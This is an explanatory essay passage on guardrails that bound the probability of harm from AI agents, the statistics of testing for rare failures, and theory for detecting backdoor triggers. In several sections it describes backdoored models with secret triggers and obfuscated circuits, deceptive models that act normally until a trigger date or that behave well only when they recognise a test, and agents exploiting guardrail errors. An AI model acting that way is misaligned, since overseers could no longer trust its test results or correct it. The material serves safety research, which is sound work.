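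If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, its posterior stays at or above 0.0001 with 99 per cent probability. This limit is almost the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 1 per cent, its only rival gives it 100 per cent, and both give the same probabilities to all later observations. If that first observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.000101 and stays there.

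### The weak bound and the sharper one

Let hᵢ be the probability of harm from an action according to theory i. The weak bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most

the largest value of pᵢhᵢ / (δ × prior of the true theory)

at every step and for every action. The true theory is one of those over which we take the largest value. As long as its posterior is at least δ times its prior, its own term is at least the true probability of harm.

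In the example, the divisor is 0.0001. A theory with a posterior of 0.00001 that predicts certain harm would add only 0.00001 to an average over theories, but it raises the weak bound to at least 0.1. More plausible theories can raise the bound much further. If the leading theory has nearly all the posterior probability and predicts a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, the weak bound is about 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to fall to 0.1, the leading theory would have to predict a chance of harm of no more than one in 100,000.

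The sharper bound uses fewer theories but takes each one's forecast without adjustment, so the leading theory's forecast of 0.1 per cent now counts as just 0.1 per cent. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept, and the highest hᵢ among the kept theories is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

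The proof requires only that the true theory's posterior be at least α. Simply keeping every theory with a posterior of at least α, and no others, would therefore give the same guarantee, with a bound that is never higher.

Both bounds depend on the prior of the true theory. The table shows the effect of the theory with a posterior of 0.00001, which predicts certain harm. Here δ = 0.01, α is just below its limit, and more plausible theories have most of the posterior probability.

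| Prior of the true theory | Limit on α | Weak bound is at least | Effect on the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | None |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1 | Raises it to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 10 | Raises it to 1 |

Nobody knows this prior, because nobody knows which theory is true. Developers have to assume a minimum value for it, and the smaller that value is, the larger the number of strange theories that can block an action.

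### Independent data

The result is simpler if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and no two theories describe the same distribution. The posterior of the true theory then tends to 1, so from some point on it is always the highest. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior pᵢ and predicted chance of harm hᵢ, and uses that theory's hᵢ as its bound. If the true theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts a 2 per cent chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 0.05 and predicts 60 per cent, the products are 0.018 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses the rival's 60 per cent. A rival with a lower posterior than the true theory can have a higher product only if it predicts a higher chance of harm, so once the true theory has the highest posterior, the bound is never below the true chance of harm.

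This version needs neither δ nor the prior of the truth, but its guarantee is asymptotic and holds only from some unknown step onward, whereas the other two bounds hold from the first step. Early on, the truth might have a posterior of 0.1 and predict a 50 per cent chance of harm, while a rival theory with a posterior of 0.9 predicts 6 per cent. The guardrail would then use the rival's 6 per cent, because the rival's posterior multiplied by its predicted chance of harm is higher (0.054 against 0.05). An agent's observations also depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent.

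### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random string of ten 0s and 1s that the agent can see. A hidden string of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its string and the hidden string both have a 1, and each payout varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden strings is a theory, and all the theories have the same prior.

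The machine explodes and ends the episode if any single reward exceeds a threshold, set at the best arm's expected average reward. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues designed this setup to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes last at most 25 steps and end early if the guardrail rejects every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

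One guardrail used the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. It prevented nearly all explosions when it allowed only very small risks, but many episodes ended in an explosion when it allowed risks of up to 10 per cent per step. A risk of exactly 10 per cent at every step gives about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion within 25 steps. So even a perfect estimate of harm doesn't make an agent safe if the threshold is too high for the number of actions.

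A guardrail that averaged over theories prevented every explosion at low thresholds, but allowed many at higher ones and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail. The sharper bound rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail.

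The theorem doesn't cover those middling values. Each theory's prior is 1/1,024, so a 99 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00001, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without a guardrail, estimates made with larger values of α were at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But that good overall record came from less dangerous actions, and for actions with a true risk of 50 per cent, large values of α usually gave estimates that were too low.

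### If the true theory is not on the list

The guarantee fails if the true theory has a prior of zero. Suppose a coin is fair, but the guardrail considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time or that it does so 40 per cent of the time. Its posterior keeps swinging forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. After 12 more tails than heads, the 40 per cent theory has a posterior above 99 per cent. With α = 0.01, the guardrail then ignores the 60 per cent theory. If an action does harm whenever the next toss is heads, the guardrail estimates the risk at 40 per cent when the true risk is 50 per cent.

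With independent data, the posterior at least concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in predicting observations, but those theories could still be wrong about harm, especially if harm is rare in the data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reply that a list of all theories expressible in natural language, mathematics and computer code would include every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that the truth is on the list, but a list that long can give most theories only a tiny prior. If the prior halves with every bit in a theory's description, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and a complete theory of the world would need far more than 100 bits.

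The 2024 paper leaves open whether partial theories, which don't model the whole world, could give similar bounds. A person judging a risky plan, for example, imagines how it might go wrong using only a partial theory.

### What counts as harm

The bound treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, but it doesn't define harm, and philosophers disagree about the definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts causal accounts, on which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, with counterfactual ones, on which a decision harms someone if they would otherwise have been better off. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a fatal dose that a colleague would have given a minute later. The nurse harmed the patient on the causal account but, roughly, not on the counterfactual one.

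Bengio and colleagues suggest treating each interpretation of a safety rule as part of a theory. The guardrail can then block an action if it is too dangerous under at least one plausible interpretation. This protects against choosing a wrong interpretation, but a harmful action may still get through if the correct interpretation was never included.

The records of past harm might also be wrong. As long as the recording works, the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so more data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records count as evidence against the correct theory.

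### Approximating the posterior

Computing exact posteriors was easy with 1,024 theories but is infeasible for theories of the real world. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agrees that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

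In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio (2024) proposes training neural networks to estimate the posteriors. He argues that the estimates can approach the exact values with more computation, without unlimited data, so more computation would make the system safer. However, the guardrail in the worked example must distinguish a posterior of 0.0001 from one of 0.00001, and an estimate with an error of 0.001 is too inaccurate to do so. The guardrail must also search for the most alarming theory that is still plausible before every action.

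Bengio also asks how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates. An agent that looks for actions the guardrail will approve might regularly choose the few whose risk the network badly underestimates.

### Refusing too much

A guardrail that refuses everything satisfies both bounds, and Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how many harmless actions theirs would refuse. Some theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, a theory can agree with the truth until tomorrow and then predict disaster whatever the agent does.

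The prior on the truth determines how many such theories can block an action. Suppose again that the true theory takes 100 bits and δ = 0.01, but that the true theory now has nearly all the posterior probability. A variant that fits the data equally well stays above the cutoff if it takes up to 106 extra bits to write down, about as much as 13 characters of text, which leaves room for a great many false alarms.

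As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, similar to the mentors who answer an agent's requests for help. Raising α would also reduce the refusals, but the theorem would no longer apply.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed building the predictor as a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported initial funding of $30 million. Bengio said at the time that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

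*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets out the design, in which the training data distinguish facts from claims. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can be included as a fact, but a statement by the Flat Earth Society is included only as something the society said. The system must then estimate whether the claim is true, so users can ask what is likely to be true and not just what people would say.

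The Scientist AI also learns from a fixed set of data, so training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. If developers rewarded a system whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to predict bank failures, because depositors would react by withdrawing their money and make the banks fail.

The guardrail refuses an action if taking it, rather than abstaining, would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 1 to 2 per cent and from one to two in a million both raise them by about 0.7, so the rule limits the relative increase in risk. It uses the posterior estimate, which averages over theories, with margins for approximation errors. The 2024 bound instead uses the most pessimistic plausible theory, so it gives more protection when the posterior puts most of its weight on false theories.

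The main theorem concerns a different risk, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. It states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Among predictors picked at random, as they are before training, R is the largest share that is dangerous at any level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. The theorem multiplies the two, so if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. They don't measure either number, so the theorem doesn't provide a numerical bound.

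A commenter on a LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself, and could acquire the equivalent of goals wherever its model doesn't match reality. The theorem allows for such hidden goals only by counting them in R and C. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also concede that the predictor might have internal knowledge it can't express in words. According to a summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie". That is reassuring for a user who relies on its confident answers, but it helps a guardrail only if uncertainty leads to refusal.

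The guarantee excludes honest mistakes, misuse and adversarial inputs. It also measures harm by the posterior, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. When LawZero announced the paper in July 2026, it claimed there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the predictor, but whoever sets the guardrail's threshold must still choose between more refusals and more risk.

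### Guardrails under construction

LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. Bengio told Rob Wiblin that the predictor could soon improve the monitors that companies already use around AI agents. The 2026 paper, however, specifies what separating facts from claims must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and test the core components at scale.

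Other guardrails estimate harm without a Bayesian bound. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a learned world model to predict the consequences of an agent's proposed action. It scores both the immediate danger and the risk accumulated over earlier steps, then allows, pauses or blocks the action. The second score is for actions that look harmless on their own but complete a dangerous sequence. Because the scores come from a trained model and not from a maximum over plausible theories, the Bayesian theorem does not guarantee that they are high enough.

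## What tests can certify about rare failures and hidden triggers

A developer who can't calculate a bound on the chance of harm can try to measure that chance by running the system many times and counting the failures. If the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use, the count supports the same kind of bounded-error guarantee as PAC learning. The number of tests needed rises steeply as the tolerated failure rate falls. Methods that need fewer tests rely on further assumptions, which may not hold if someone has hidden a failure on purpose.

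### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, we need enough tests that a system with failure rate p would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time. This requires

n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

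Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases these numbers to about 4.6 million and 4.6 billion.

The confidence level here describes the testing procedure. A system with a failure rate of p or more would pass at most one time in 20, but the probability that a particular system is good enough also depends on how likely that was before testing. A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is p/10, it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3/p tests. If the testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4.7/p tests for the same confidence level.

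A low failure rate may still mean many failures. A model that fails once in a million queries and answers a billion a day fails about 1,000 times a day. Developers would need about 58 billion tests without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model has at least a 95 per cent chance of handling a billion uses without one. Someone also has to judge whether each output is a failure. At one minute each, one person would need 5.7 years without a break to judge 3 million outputs.

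### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers met this limit in aircraft control. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers the traditional targets for life-critical systems, a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, a single unit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

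Extrapolating from earlier bugs doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities. If the program handles ten inputs a second, the 10⁻⁹ target allows a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 fixes. Even if the trend continues that far, finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

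They also reject redundancy as a shortcut. Suppose two separately written programs each fail on one input in 30,000. If they fail independently, both fail together on about one input in 900 million. About 90,000 tests can establish each program's failure rate, but the joint failure rate also depends on whether the failures are independent. Checking the joint rate directly would take about 2.7 billion tests.

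Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini on the same limit. It also notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but recognises that these tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

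### General capability as a success rate

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning covers every instance, whereas evaluators measure general capability as an average over a set of tasks. For example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

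This figure depends heavily on the reliability required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. Extrapolating such a curve from these two points would put the 99 per cent horizon at about seven seconds. Showing a success rate above 99 per cent at any one length would take about 300 tasks of that length without a failure.

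METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave the same model a 50 per cent horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on a revised set of tasks. A correction in March then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so these tasks no longer measure the strongest models well. A horizon also describes performance across METR's mix of tasks, so a model with a 16-hour horizon can still fail a task that takes a person a minute.

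### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Evaluators need fewer tests if they get more information from each one. A chatbot test usually records only whether the output contains something unwanted, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if 1,000 queries all produce harmless responses, these probabilities show which queries were most likely to produce a harmful one.

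Their method extrapolates from the highest values:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
3. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the top one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail.

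Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the top query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the top query in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under a straight-line extrapolation it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2 per cent for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the top query in 100,000.

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling.

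The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

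In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a system prompt would make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the simpler method.

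None of these forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have taken too much compute. The method also has no error bars, and it assumes that the ten highest scores already belong to the tail that matters. If a model gives harmful instructions only after a secret password, queries without the password may all have tiny elicitation probabilities, and a line fitted to the highest of them would not predict the harmful responses.

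### Searching for rare outputs and reweighting them

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The rare event in their experiments is a model ranking a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next, given random text from a specified distribution. The paper tests small language models with one, two and four layers on eight such distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish words.

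The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton estimated them from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, then allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would rarely produce one of the events.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the rare event more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes every input that causes it 1,000 times as likely. The event now occurs about 66 times in 65,536 runs. Counting each occurrence as 1/1,000 gives an estimate that is correct on average. The methods find a suitable distribution by calculating which changes to the input would favour the target token.

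This works only if the search finds inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from the input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Extrapolating inside the network

Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses activations, the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. It splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the method counts how many of them would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, much as the redundancy argument does for separately written programs, but uncorrelated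 parts can still depend on each other.

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, followed by the decomposition, and both beat ordinary sampling. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know these probabilities in a real application. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as zero, and the decomposition tended to overestimate them.

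Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, even though each stage involves only a one-in-ten event.

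The best method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under that rule, the decomposition beats the staged method because it tends to overestimate. When the penalties are about equal, the staged method does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties on the two-layer model.

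The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the standard error is about 48 per cent. The estimators' errors vary much more than this from token to token. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic tool that cannot certify safety. The method samples activations from a fitted distribution, and some of them may not correspond to any possible text.

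ARC has since turned to methods that use no samples. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC made outperforming random sampling its main research goal in 2025. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieve this goal for a simple kind of network with random weights. Their algorithm starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximates how each layer changes it. The description includes averages, correlations between pairs of neurons and, for more accuracy, relationships among larger groups.

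For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, the algorithm can provably reach a small target error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. In one experiment, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30 per cent. Those probabilities are roughly 100 times too small for that many samples to measure.

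The proof covers untrained networks with certain activation functions, averaged over their random weights. The algorithm doesn't account for the structure that training gives the weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that an estimator for trained networks may need a record of the training process. They conjecture that, with such information, reasoning about a network's internal mechanisms can always match sampling. Even for random networks, they don't know whether this holds as the number of layers grows.

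Developers could also use a reliable estimator to make a model safer, by training the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe even if the catastrophe never occurred during training. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause failures and trains on them. Methods based on activations could in principle work without finding such inputs.

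### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Someone with access to a model can also deliberately add a rare failure, called a backdoor, that makes the model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable by anyone who inspects the model without being given an input that triggers them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They describe a game about functions that answer yes or no:

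1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class.
2. Chance selects the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f\* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on the trigger, but differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or f\* and the trigger, with equal probability, and must tell which.

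The attacker must be able to insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. Without this condition, defence can be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose each function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose f to answer "yes" to the trigger and f\* to answer "yes" to some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would almost always see a function with one special input and be asked about a different input.

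### How a defender can outvote a backdoor

With unlimited computing power, the defender can predict the function's answer on the suspicious input from its answers on other inputs. The defender draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the function's answers and applies a standard learning method to them. Each batch has at most about a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ, so the answers in most batches all match f's. The defender repeats this with many batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

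How well this works depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest achievable chance of error is proportional to dε, until it equals that of guessing. With enough batches, their proof gives an error of at most about 15dε, or 0.15 per cent if d = 100 and ε is one in a million.

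The defence gets easier as the trigger gets rarer, even though a rarer trigger is harder to find by random testing. A function that changes its answer on very few inputs must be unusual for its class, and learning from its other answers exposes the exception. Unlike ordinary tests, the defence also doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The method fails when ε is around 1/d or larger. Suppose the inputs are d points on which the class allows every pattern of answers. The attacker can change the answer at the trigger alone, and the answers at the other points contain no information about the correct one.

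### Limits on efficient defence

The general method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently PAC learnable class has an efficient defence when ε is small enough. The defender can use the efficient learner to make the predictions.

Some defences need no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject any input that leads to an unusually deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability below one in a million, because each such leaf receives at most 1 in 2³⁰ of the inputs.

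A backdoor can't easily avoid deep leaves. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output on only 1/2⁶⁰ of inputs, then a + b must be at least 60. The original leaf is almost certainly shallower than 30, so the new one must be deeper than 30. Checking a leaf's depth takes only one run of the tree.

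Christiano and colleagues prove that, if certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence works for every circuit of polynomial size. These circuits include practically any fast computation on yes-or-no inputs. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, changes its answer on the trigger and then obfuscates the program. Obfuscating it means rewriting it so that nobody can work out in reasonable time how it differs from the original. An efficient defender can then do almost no better than guess.

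The obstacle is computing time, not a lack of information. If a circuit takes a million bits to describe, d is at most a million. If the attacker changes the circuit's answer on one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely inputs, 15dε is less than one in 10²², so a defender with unlimited time would almost never be wrong. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces functions this well hidden. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers of operations.

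### When tests no longer resemble use

The 3/p rule applies only to inputs drawn from the test distribution. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. With k = 1,000, developers need 3 billion clean tests to certify a failure rate of one in a million in use. If some inputs can occur in use but never in testing, no finite k exists, and the tests provide no guarantee about those inputs.

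Changes in how people use a system can make k large without any hostile intent. Jones and colleagues study only an increase in the number of queries, and assume that the distribution of queries stays the same. They suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial, and updating the forecasts during deployment. The forecasts could then account for new uses, but only after people have started sending such queries.

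Hostile users choose their inputs, so one who finds a query that always works can send it every time and share it with others, however rare it was in the tests. Even a query that seldom works may be enough, because the attacker can repeat it. If a query has a 1 per cent chance of producing the harmful output, about 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once. The attackers that Jones and colleagues simulated did not adapt their queries to the model's responses, but real attackers can.

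A model that recognises tests can defeat them without an outside attacker. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no test input suggests that year, any number of tests will miss the failure.

Tests can also mislead when a model recognises most of them but not all. Suppose a model would fail on one request in 1,000, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 99 per cent of the time. It then fails only one test in 100,000. Normally, 3,000 clean tests would establish a failure rate below one in 1,000, but this model has about a 97 per cent chance of passing them all. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is 100 times the rate measured in tests. Developers could compensate by running 100 times as many tests, but they would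 have to know how often the model recognises a test.

Wu and Hilton suggest a test distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. Developers would then estimate the chance that the model does something catastrophic on that distribution, with catastrophe defined so strictly that a well-behaved model could not meet the definition by accident. Importance sampling would have to find an input that the model treats as real use, but methods based on activations might not. Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, have tried their estimators only on single tokens and models of up to four layers, so nobody yet knows whether these methods could reveal such a failure in a large model.
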